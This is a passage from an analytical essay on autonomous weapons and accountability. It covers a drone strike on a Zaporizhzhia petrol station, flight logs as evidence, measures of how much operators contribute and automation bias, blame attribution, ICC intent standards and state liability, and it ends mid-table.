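All of these accounts go back to the same investigation, so the number of outlets repeating a version doesn't make it more likely to be true. The more detailed accounts mention a particular station. Rzeczpospolita writes that operators sent the drone to the area of a specific station, and other accounts could have kept "the area" and dropped the station. The version with a particular station is probably right. But Censor.NET's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* reports a Ukrainian claim that the software could also recognise petrol stations. If so, it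 may have been able to find one without directions.

If people chose the station, the software only picked a point to hit within it, which is much less than the headlines suggest. The weapon might well count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Its known failure was that it didn't steer around a building, not that it misidentified anything. A pilot aiming at the same tanks would have put the same people in danger. If people chose only the area, the case resembles the river crossing, and perhaps nobody decided to attack that station.

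In either version, people chose what kind of thing to attack, because somebody trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The pattern of strikes also suggests this. The regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, said on the day of the strike that Russian forces had been attacking petrol stations in the city since the morning, according to IRTAFAX's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви*. Regionews.UA's *Росіяни атакували дроном АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026) reports a strike on another station three days later. Some of those drones may have had pilots, but drones guided by software are unlikely to have kept reaching petrol stations by chance.

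At the river crossing, the fuel lorry's driver dies because the munition's settings don't match what the commander wants, whereas in Zaporizhzhia the settings may have matched the goal quite accurately. If the people who sent the drone wanted to blow up fuel tanks in a city, a better recogniser would only have helped them do it.

### Records that would settle who chose what

To find out who chose the petrol station, investigators would start with the drone's mission file. A programmed route that ends at one forecourt shows that people chose the station, while a route that ends with a search pattern over a district suggests that the software did. The terrain images that Ukrainian specialists found might already help if they cover a narrow enough path. Investigators would also check whether the list of objects to recognise included petrol stations or only tanks.

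A log of the flight would show what the software matched, when, and with what confidence. Oktenli adds that a good log records whether the sensors agreed and whether the software's assessment changed back and forth before settling. For a swarm, investigators would need the rule for combining readings and each drone's contribution, because one drone's log can't show why the group attacked. The explosion probably destroys the log unless the drone transmits it first, but transmitting would reveal its position, and the drones over Zaporizhzhia kept radio silence.

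Oktenli also warns that even a log that nobody can alter does not prove that its sensor data was true. An enemy can slowly feed a swarm false information without making its records inconsistent. At the river, the munition's log would record a confident match with a radar, and investigators would have to examine the burnt-out vehicle to learn that it was a lorry.

Logs also don't record why anyone wanted the attack. To learn that, investigators would need the order that sent the drones to Zaporizhzhia, the instructions to whoever chose the training pictures, and the test results that the commander saw before launching. Investigators in the Patriot inquiries could question the people involved. Ukrainian investigators have the computers from the wrecks, but the orders are presumably in Russia.

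## What operators decide when they approve or supervise

Suppose the munition that found the fuel lorry had sent a picture of it to an operator, who pressed "approve". Investigators couldn't tell from even a good log whether the operator had looked at the picture or decided anything about that vehicle.

### Approving, vetoing and launching

An operator may have to approve each target before the weapon fires, may be able to veto an attack that otherwise goes ahead, or may launch the weapon and have no further contact with it. These roles roughly match levels 3, 4 and 5 on Sharkey's scale.

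An operator might see a blurred shape with something like an antenna and approve the attack. If asked why they attacked that vehicle, they could answer that the software had marked it as a radar and they saw no reason to doubt it. That may be a poor reason, but by Anscombe's test it is enough to make the attack on that vehicle intentional. The operator still intends the attack while relying on software, just as Ekelhof's pilots still intend to hit a building while relying on analysts.

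Suppose the software produces a list of forty vehicles and the operator approves the whole list without opening it. The operator intends to attack whatever is on the list but has no particular vehicle in mind. This intention is about as general as that of the operator who launches the munitions and loses contact with them.

Many real approvals probably fall between these cases. An operator may decide at the start of a shift to approve everything the software proposes. Bratman calls this kind of general intention a policy. Each press of the button carries out the policy, and the operator may give the vehicle no more thought than most people give a website's terms when they click "accept".

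An unused veto is harder to interpret. The supervisor may have seen the vehicle, taken it for a radar and decided to let the attack go ahead, or may have been watching another screen and made no decision at all. In both cases the weapon fires and the log shows that nobody intervened.

To judge whether an approval was a formality, one can ask whether the operator would still have approved if the picture had plainly shown a lorry. If so, the weapon might as well have fired by itself. An army could test this by occasionally sending operators false proposals, as airports test luggage screeners with fake images of weapons. The results would show how an operator usually behaves, but not what they were thinking when they approved a particular attack.

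### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to quantify the operator's contribution. Roughly, they ask how well someone who knew only the software's classifications could predict what the operator would do. If the prediction would always be right, the operator contributes nothing.

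They measure uncertainty by entropy, a quantity from information theory. If *X* is the operator's choice, its entropy is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of each option. An even choice between attacking and holding fire has an entropy of one bit, and a foregone conclusion has an entropy of zero. If *Y* is the software's classification and the operator has the last word, the operator's share of causal responsibility is

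Resp = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*) = [*H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] / *H*(*X*)

Here *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty about the operator's choice that remains once the classification is known, and *H*(*X*,*Y*) is the entropy of the choice and the classification together. The share runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the software labels 100 vehicles as radars and another 100 as harmless. The operator attacks 90 of the supposed radars and 10 of the supposedly harmless ones. The operator has attacked half of the 200 vehicles, so *H*(*X*) is one bit. Within each group the operator departs from the software's label one time in ten, so *H*(*X*|*Y*) is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The operator's share is 47 per cent.

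| What the operator does | Attacks on 100 "radars" | Attacks on 100 "harmless" vehicles | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Departs from it one time in a hundred | 99 | 1 | 8% |
| Departs from it one time in ten | 90 | 10 | 47% |
| Tosses a coin | About 50 | About 50 | 100% |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 100 | 0% |

An operator who can only refuse the software's proposals, and can't attack vehicles it has passed over, has less influence. If they refuse one proposal in ten, their share is about 24 per cent.

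Douer and Meyer then calculate what a perfectly rational operator would do, combining the software's classification with their own observation and giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. When the software is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent. When it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. So better software can leave the operator with almost nothing to contribute, even if the rules still require their approval.

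However, an operator has reason to override even excellent software if they disagree strongly with its designers about how bad each kind of mistake is. When the software is three times as good as the operator, such a disagreement can raise the operator's share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. At the river crossing, an operator who cared much more about sparing lorries than the designers did would often refuse doubtful matches.

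Douer and Meyer's model can give the same score to an operator who must approve attacks and one who can only veto them. They infer that the difference between these arrangements is sometimes smaller than people think. But their calculation ignores time and assumes the operator always pays attention. If the operator falls asleep, a weapon that fires unless vetoed will still fire, while one that needs approval won't.

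Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model in two laboratory experiments. Participants sorted signals from noise with the help of systems of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the share that participants contributed and with how responsible they said they were. However, participants who were bad at the task and had a very good system relied on it too little, so they contributed more than they should have and the results were worse.

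### Why the share isn't a measure of blame

The operator's share in the model measures how far their choices vary independently of the software, not how much thought went into them. An operator who studies every picture carefully and agrees with the software because it is right each time has a share of zero, while one who tosses a coin has a share of 100 per cent.

The share is also an average over many cases, so it can't show who caused a particular strike. Douer and Meyer describe an older measure for single events. Under this measure, a person's responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's choice made a difference. If the munition couldn't attack the lorry without the operator's approval, the operator's choice already made a difference, so *N* is 0 and the operator's responsibility is 1. If three operators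 all approved and one approval was enough, two of them would have had to refuse before the third could save the lorry, so *N* is 2 and each operator's responsibility is one third.

An operator who approves everything therefore has a share of zero on average, because knowing the operator's habits doesn't help predict the outcome beyond what the software already determines. The operator still has full causal responsibility for the strike on the lorry, since a refusal that day would have saved the driver.

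Neither number shows whether the operator deserves blame. That depends on what they could have seen, how long they had, and what their superiors had told them about the software. The army may also have given them a duty they couldn't fulfil. Douer and Meyer distinguish "role responsibility", meaning the duties someone must answer for, from causal responsibility. An operator who has the duty but hardly any influence may become what some writers call a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. But a low share doesn't excuse an operator by itself. Their share may be low because they never looked at the pictures, which is a reason to blame them.

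### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. It can lead people to act on bad advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Operators who approve attacks are mainly at risk of errors of commission. Supervisors who can veto attacks face the less familiar risk of failing to stop a mistaken one.

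Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, based on the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. How much people over-relied on the AI depended on their background in the subject. The pattern resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about something are overconfident.

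In May 2025 researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 per cent of cases and the civilians in 9 per cent.

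These figures understate the risk because they include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate from a statistical model that cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of following the AI when it was wrong, and civilians about 18 per cent. The cadets also behaved roughly as one would want officers to. They switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was a person or a machine.

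Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the difference, though they don't claim to have proved it. Other differences between the groups could also explain it. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, while the cadets attended one American academy and took it three years later. The cadets also did much better in the practice rounds (77 per cent correct, against 52 for the civilians), although the statistical model adjusts for this.

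Another of Kahn and colleagues' results, which they call algorithm aversion, is probably misleading. Both groups seem to have rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of cases, but this may have little to do with distrust, since the count appears to include people who kept their first answer because it was already right. With five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, 702 civilians would receive such advice in about 1,560 rounds, whether or not they agreed with it. That is close to the paper's count of 1,592.

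Operators can also cause deaths by distrusting a system that is correct. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more reliance on a machine. Participants saw eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or ally. A robot gave its opinion, participants could change their answer, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.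 The robot said it could be wrong, and it disagreed with participants at random half of the time.

When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their answers in 58.3 per cent of cases, and the 423 in the second did so in 67.3 per cent. In the first experiment, initial answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made little difference. In the second experiment, even a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box changed people's answers 65.1 per cent of the time.

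The participants still thought for themselves to some extent. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, their accuracy in the first experiment would have fallen to about 46 per cent. They were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round. In the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to it made sense if they were right, but they had bad evidence about who was the better judge, and they were deciding whether to kill someone.

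Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation. That may not be enough, because their own participants had already committed to an answer, with no time limit. But they had no way to check. Participants in the easier rounds of the aircraft task could still look at the wings and tail, and they followed wrong advice much less often.

An Australian experiment also suggests that it matters whether operators can check what software tells them. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had participants decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled objects on the screen. In fairly simple scenes, where people trusted their own eyes, the labels made no significant difference. This fits the ResQu model too,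 in which operators contribute most when they have information of their own. An operator who sees only the picture that the munition has already classified has little such information.

Even so, being able to check the AI's suggestions isn't always enough. In *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint about cadets and officers acting as drone operators, some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong, but participants were more likely to make the wrong choice with its help than without it.

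### Better software and less attentive operators

Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more of these errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. The river crossing example shows why that might happen. With a loose threshold and busy roads, the software matches about 60 vehicles in two hours, and about 50 of them aren't radars. An operator who has to approve each match would refuse most of them and soon learn to look closely. With a strict threshold and quiet roads, the operator gets seven or eight proposals and sees a false one only about once every two operations. Because approving would be right nearly every time, the operator could easily stop looking closely.

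Workload matters as well. An operator who gets sixty proposals in two hours has two minutes for each, which is manageable. But if the army gives the same operator ten areas to cover, that drops to twelve seconds.

If the army orders operators to trust the software, what looks like automation bias may be obedience. Kahn and colleagues point out that the mistake then comes from decisions higher up. They make a similar point about Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases for suspected combatants. Early reports said operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the military's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders accepted. Whoever sets those levels decides how many wrong names reach the operators, just as the munition's designers decide how many lorries reach them.

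### Feeling responsible

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) studied how responsible operators feel. They tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Playing drone operators, the participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies, with or without an AI's recommendation. Some scenarios were easy, because there was no risk to civilians or no good reason to attack. In others, an attack could harm civilians, and holding fire could endanger allied troops.

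After each decision, participants rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating was 75.22 when they decided alone and 69.11 when the AI advised them. It was 73.26 when they had 15 seconds to decide and 70.82 when they had 4. Participants attacked in about 96 per cent of the scenarios that clearly justified it and about 60 per cent of the difficult ones. Salatino and colleagues report that neither the AI nor the time limit affected how often they attacked.

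A difference of six points on a 200-point scale is small, and people who rate themselves at 69 still feel largely responsible. The experiment gives little support to the fear that officers will stop feeling responsible for a killing if a computer advised it. *Split-Second Decisions* also reports that participants felt less responsible when working with an AI, but seemed to adjust how responsible they felt when its advice was wrong. In that study, time pressure did not make them follow bad advice more often. By contrast, Salatino and colleagues report that when Tatasciore and Loft had people manage unmanned vehicles, participants caught fewer of the automation's mistakes with 12 seconds, the time the overworked operator at the river would have, than with 25.

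When an operator doesn't feel responsible for an action, the person who ordered it may not feel responsible either. In *Only giving orders?* (2018), Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard had volunteers take turns as a commander, an agent and a victim, with the commander ordering the agent to give the victim painful shocks. In addition to self-reports, the researchers used "intentional binding", the tendency to perceive an action and its result as closer together in time when one has acted voluntarily. By this measure, agents had a weaker sense of control when they followed orders than when they chose freely, and commanders also had a weaker sense of control when they gave the orders.

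So the feeling of responsibility doesn't simply pass up the chain. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, summarise earlier research which found that dividing an operation among the members of a hierarchy spreads responsibility between them and can make people readier to do harm. An autonomous weapon adds designers and software to this chain. Feeling less responsible doesn't necessarily make a person less responsible, but someone who doesn't feel responsible for a strike has less reason to look at the picture again, and may be less ready to accept the responsibility that the tracing condition requires.

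### Whom onlookers blame

Malle, Magar and Scheutz gave people a story in which a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent must decide whether to launch or cancel a strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but put a child's life at risk. According to *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, people held the human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed the machines about equally for either choice.

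One possible explanation is that people see a pilot who launches as carrying out the mission, with the chain of command behind them, and a pilot who cancels as acting alone. They may not think of a machine as having superiors in the same way. If operators expect this judgement, a supervisor with a veto has a personal reason not to use it. Others may never hear of a veto that saves a lorry, but they will know who vetoed the strike if it spares a radar that then helps to kill an aircrew.

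It is less clear whether people generally blame machines more or less than humans. The same article describes a study of traffic accidents in which participants held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident. In another study, participants judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it, and put more of the blame on the automation and its designers. The results probably depend heavily on how the story is worded and what kind of machine it involves. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) examines how people judge cause, blame and foreseeability when AI is part of a chain of events leading to harm. The distinction matters because someone can think that the munition caused the lorry driver's death and still blame only the commander.

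The surveys are not evidence of who deserves the blame. If 80 per cent of respondents blamed the operator for the lorry, they might all have overlooked that the operator had four seconds, or that the designers knew the threshold was too loose. The surveys are better evidence of the pressure that a government or a military investigator may face after a strike, because people can easily picture an operator at a screen and find it harder to be angry with a matching threshold.

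### Operators in Ukraine and operators in simulations

American forces have already reduced the number of people who work on each target. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System to identify targets, performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the Iraq war. If they handled as many targets, the staff time per target fell by about 99 per cent. In the war against Iran, the same software reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. An analyst who spends an hour on a building has more chances to notice a nursery than one who spends a minute, though some of the lost time was surely dispensable clerical work.

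Ukraine also uses software, including Delta and Kropyva, to combine sensor data and produce recommendations. But people have mostly chosen the targets for its small attack drones, and the pilots work in conditions very unlike a laboratory. Many fly from basements or dugouts near the front while Russian forces hunt for them with drones and artillery. They often search for a target on a poor video feed, with limited battery and under jamming.

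A pilot who finds a vehicle this way and locks the drone onto it has clearly formed an intention about that vehicle. The picture gets clearer as the drone approaches, but the radio link often fails close to the ground, where software takes over the steering. This software can make the drone better at carrying out the pilot's decision, but it can also make that decision harder to correct, because the pilot loses the power to abort the attack just when they might have recognised a mistake.

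The experiments differ from operators' work, and the differences don't all bias the results the same way. The survey at West Point took a median of 12 minutes and the participants were not under fire, while an operator may be on duty for many hours. In the aircraft task about half of the advice was wrong, whereas a system that an army would buy should be right far more often. If Lyell and Coiera are correct, operators of such a system will be less alert than the participants were. On the other hand, soldiers have colleagues to ask, and they can wait and look again. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot advisers in military decisions, points out that most earlier experiments on robots' moral influence offered only two options.

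Holbrook and colleagues say their task doesn't resemble real military procedures for identifying threats. Neither the two thirds of decisions reversed in their experiment nor the 8 per cent figure from the West Point survey is a reliable guide to how often soldiers will reverse a decision when a computer disagrees, because the rates depend too much on the task. Comparisons within one experiment are more informative, because only one thing changes. They give fairly good evidence that people rely more on a machine when they are unsure, and that advice from an AI makes military participants feel slightly less responsible.

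These experiments provide the least evidence about supervisors with a veto, because participants always made the final choice themselves. No participant had to watch a system that was nearly always right and would attack unless stopped. The best evidence on that role is still the record of the Patriot crews in 2003, who had learned to trust a largely automatic system. An army could study the role in exercises with full-length shifts, realistic workloads and a few planted errors, and count how many of the errors supervisors stop.

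## What courts must prove about intention and knowledge

Exercises can show how often supervisors overlook an error, but a criminal court has to decide what a particular person knew and wanted at the time. Lawyers call this the mental element of a crime, or *mens rea*. Nobody at the river wanted to hit the fuel lorry, so a prosecution over the driver's death depends mainly on whether knowing it might happen is enough to satisfy that element.

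### Intent and knowledge at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for war crimes under the Rome Statute, a 1998 treaty. Two of the crimes in the treaty are relevant to the river crossing. The first is intentionally directing an attack against civilians, with a parallel crime for civilian objects such as the lorry. The second is launching an attack knowing that it will cause incidental harm to civilians that is clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

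The first crime doesn't require anyone to die. It does require that the accused intended civilians to be the object of the attack. Article 30 of the Statute sets the general rule for what counts as intent, which applies unless the Statute provides otherwise:

- People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it.
- They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it, or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".
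- They know of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists.

The operator who launched the munitions clearly meant to launch them, so the dispute is about whether the operator also intended the consequence. In 2007 a chamber of the Court accepted that a person could intend a consequence by foreseeing the risk of it and accepting that risk. Lawyers in continental Europe call this *dolus eventualis*. The closest concept in English-speaking countries is recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Later chambers rejected this reading. In 2014 the appeals judges in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, held that the law requires the accused to have foreseen the consequence as virtually certain.

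A mistake about the facts excuses the accused under Article 32 if it means they lacked the required intent or knowledge. An operator who honestly mistakes a lorry for a radar doesn't intend to attack a civilian vehicle, even if a more careful operator would have noticed the difference.

German prosecutors reached a similar result in a real case. In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, called in an American air strike on two fuel lorries that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz in Afghanistan. The strike killed around a hundred people, many of them civilians. The prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because Klein had believed that only insurgents were near the lorries.

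### "Wilfully" and the dispute over recklessness

Additional Protocol I uses a different word, "wilfully". Under Article 85, attacking civilians is a grave breach if the attacker acts wilfully and causes death or serious injury. States must prosecute people suspected of grave breaches or hand them over to another state for trial. The ICRC's 1987 commentary explains that "wilfully" covers a person who isn't certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. It doesn't cover ordinary negligence, where the person never thought about the result.

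The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this explanation in 2003 when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. The judges held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians attacks them wilfully. If there was doubt whether a victim was a civilian, the prosecution had to show that no reasonable person could have believed the victim was a combatant.

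A national court that follows the Galić judgment could therefore convict an operator whom the ICC would have to acquit. The legal scholar Marta Bo examines this difference in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (2021). People who misuse an autonomous weapon will often be taking a risk rather than aiming at civilians, since they launch it knowing that it sometimes picks the wrong target. If the ICC's crime excludes recklessness, much of that conduct falls outside it.

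The text of the ICC Statute seems to rule out convicting someone of this crime for recklessness alone. The crime comes from the Protocol, and the phrase "unless otherwise provided" leaves some room for an exception. But the Statute uses "intentionally" where the Protocol uses "wilfully", and Article 22 requires judges to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. The negotiators also had a draft paragraph on recklessness and left it out.

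One policy objection to a recklessness standard is that nearly every attack in war puts some civilians at risk, so officers may hesitate to order lawful attacks if they could go to prison for a bad outcome. But a risk has to be unjustified to count as reckless, and the law of war already obliges commanders to take feasible precautions. The objection is somewhat weaker for a weapon with a measured error rate, because the commander can find out roughly how large the risk is before taking it.

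Courts can also infer intent from the choice of weapon. In 1995 Croatian Serb forces fired rockets with cluster warheads at Zagreb. Milan Martić had ordered the attacks, and his defence pointed to military targets in the city. The Yugoslav tribunal held that the rockets were too inaccurate to hit specific targets there, that Martić knew what they would do in a crowded city, and that he had attacked civilians. A commander who sent munitions with a loose targeting threshold over busy roads could face the same argument.

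### Four people at the river

Four people might face investigation after a strike at the river. The table gives the likely results for the crime of attacking civilians.

| Person | Under the ICC's standard | If recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Operator who knew of a school in the area | Guilty only if they knew that an attack on it was virtually certain | Guilty if they knew of an unjustified risk to it |
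| Commander who knew the error rate | Probably not guilty, unless mistakes were virtually certain | Guilty if the risk was unjustified |
| Designer who hid test results | Almost certainly not guilty | Possibly, but hard to connect to the attack |
| Crew that could foresee nothing | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The operator's case depends on what else they knew. A school somewhere in 400 square kilometres isn't a target for munitions that attack vehicles. But suppose a reconnaissance picture showed a television van with a dish in the schoolyard, and the operator knew that the munitions would search the school's village and nearly always misidentified such vans as radars. An attack on the van was then close to certain.

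The operator's lawyer might reply that the operator was aiming at radars and regretted any harm to the school, so the harm was incidental. The prosecution would then have to show that the harm was clearly excessive and that the operator knew this. That defence would suit a case where the munition attacked a radar beside the school. It is weaker for the van, because the munition attacks the van itself and the operator knew that the van was civilian.

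The commander knew the error rate was one in a thousand, and so knew there was a 39 per cent chance of at least one mistake. That is a serious risk but far below virtual certainty. At the same error rate, about 4,600 vehicles would have to pass before the chance reached 99 per cent.

The result also depends on how many operations a court considers together. If the commander runs ten such operations, each with a 39 per cent chance of at least one mistake, the chance of at least one mistake across all ten is 99.3 per cent. A prosecutor might therefore be able to prove virtual certainty by charging the whole campaign, but will struggle to do so by charging a single strike. The ICC does consider campaigns, as it did in its 2024 arrest warrants for senior Russian officers over strikes on Ukraine's power grid.

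Even then, the prosecution has to prove that the commander intended civilians to be the object of attack, which takes more than showing that some civilian vehicle would be hit. A court might infer that intention, as one did from the rockets fired on Zagreb, if a loose threshold on busy roads meant that most of the munitions would hit something other than a radar. The inference is hardly plausible with a tight threshold on quiet roads.

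Suppose the designer hid the poor test results to keep a contract. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person who helps with a crime is guilty only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it, and this designer's purpose was money. There may also be no crime to help with, because the deception kept the commander from knowing about the risk. The Statute also covers committing a crime through an innocent person, but the designer would need the intent required for the crime and enough control over the attack to count as its perpetrator.

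Timing is also a difficulty, because a war crime must be connected with an armed conflict and the designer may have hidden the results in peacetime. In later work, Bo argues that programmers can have enough control over a weapon's behaviour for its effects to be causally attributable to them. That would help a prosecutor link the designer to the harm, but the prosecutor would still have to prove the mental element. Charges under national law, such as fraud or manslaughter, look more promising.

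The crew are in the same position as the people who launched well-tested munitions at a lorry with a folded crane. They didn't mean to attack a civilian, didn't know that they would, and weren't aware of any unusual risk. A court couldn't convict them under any standard discussed so far. If this is also a gap in moral responsibility, a criminal court can't fill it without punishing people for bad luck.

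### Why a munition is not a subordinate

Article 28 of the Rome Statute also makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under their effective command and control if three conditions hold. The crimes must result from the commander's failure to control those forces properly. The commander must have known, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes. And the commander must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, stop them, or report them for investigation.

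"Should have known" is a much lower bar than virtual certainty, but it doesn't apply to the river crossing, even though a commander who never asked about the error rate surely should have known it. Article 28 requires that the forces commit a crime, and the munition can't commit one. It has no mental element to prove, and the Court can try only human beings. The duty to report also makes little sense for a munition, because an army can take a faulty one out of service but no prosecutor could charge it.

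A pilot who honestly mistakes a lorry for a radar and destroys it commits no war crime under the ICC's standard. The commander then has nothing to answer for under Article 28, which applies only when a subordinate is guilty. The result is much the same when a munition misidentifies the target. Replacing pilots with munitions removes the cases in which a pilot would have attacked civilians on purpose, and with them the cases in which a commander would be guilty of letting it happen.

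The people around the munition are still subordinates. If the operator knowingly launched at the van in the schoolyard, and the commander had heard about earlier launches of the same kind and did nothing, Article 28 could apply. Even then, a conviction would be hard to secure. The ICC convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2016 for crimes his troops had committed in the Central African Republic. Two years later the appeals judges acquitted him, mainly because they found serious errors in the trial judges' reasoning about what measures he could have taken.

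Legislators could close part of the gap by creating an offence that doesn't depend on a subordinate's crime, such as launching an autonomous weapon without finding out its error rate. The punishment would have to be milder than for attacking civilians, because the offence is carelessness. An advantage of such an offence is that it would also cover careless commanders whose weapons happened to harm no civilians.

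### When no individual is guilty

A state can be responsible even if every individual is innocent. Under rules the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it, even when soldiers exceed their orders. Whether anyone must have been at fault depends on the obligation. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is also responsible for all acts of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations "if the case demands".

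The Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission applied these ideas to a 1998 attack in which Eritrean aircraft dropped cluster bombs near a school in the Ethiopian town of Mekele, killing dozens of civilians, including schoolchildren. The commission wasn't convinced that Eritrea had chosen to target a civilian neighbourhood. It thought it possible that someone had loaded the same wrong data into the aircraft's aiming computers and that the pilots had released their bombs on the computers' signal. It didn't need to find out who had entered the data to hold Eritrea liable, because Eritrea hadn't taken all feasible precautions.

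This helps when the designers know the error rate and the staff know the traffic, but nobody has both figures. A criminal court can't convict one person by combining what two others knew. But both groups may work for the same state, and a tribunal can ask whether the state did everything feasible to verify its targets. If it never combined the two figures, it plainly didn't. If the designers work for a private company, the state still had a duty to review the weapon before adopting it.

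*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), by Bo, Laura Bruun and Vincent Boulanin for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treats state and individual responsibility as complementary. Both are hard to establish unless it is clear what the law required of each person and investigators can reconstruct what happened. The study therefore recommends that states clarify who must do what in developing and using these weapons, and that they make traceability part of any regulation. If duties were clear, a breach would be evidence against the state and might also show what an individual knew.

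State responsibility also has a gap. An army that took every feasible precaution may have broken no rule if the munition hit the lorry because of a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target is a violation. The American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposes in *War Torts* (2016) that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war involving autonomous weapons, even if no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. She compares this to how accident law developed alongside industrial machinery.

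Victims also have trouble enforcing such claims. German courts rejected compensation claims from relatives of those killed in the strike near Kunduz, though Germany had voluntarily paid 5,000 dollars per victim. Without accepting legal liability, the United States paid 61.8 million dollars to the families of the Iranians who died when the *Vincennes* shot down their airliner. Such payments give families some compensation, but a government that admits no wrong can pay them without giving the explanation they are also owed.

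### Testing behaviour for intention

Judges usually infer intention from what people did, so some computer scientists have asked whether they could infer a program's intention the same way. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner give an influential definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). They assume an agent that assigns probabilities to what may happen and scores each result by how good it would be. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act in a case where that outcome was going to happen anyway.

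For a single outcome *O* and a chosen action *a* that scores better than every alternative, the condition is

EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*b*, with *O* as it would have been under *a*)

where EU is the expected score and *b* ranges over the alternatives to *a*. The full definition deals with sets of outcomes and requires the set to contain nothing unnecessary.

Suppose a munition more advanced than those at the river scores its options. It gains 10 points for destroying a radar, loses 20 for destroying any other vehicle, and loses 1 for being used up. Deaths don't affect the score. The software estimates a 90 per cent chance that a vehicle is a radar. Attacking has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 6, and holding fire scores 0, so the munition attacks. To find out what it intends, we suppose that each outcome happens as it would have in the attack, even though the munition holds fire, and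 recalculate the score for holding fire.

| Outcome that would happen anyway | Score for attacking | Score for holding fire | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's destruction, if it is a radar | 6 | 9 | Yes |
| The vehicle's destruction, if it isn't a radar | 6 | −2 | No |
| The deaths of the people inside | 6 | 0 | No |

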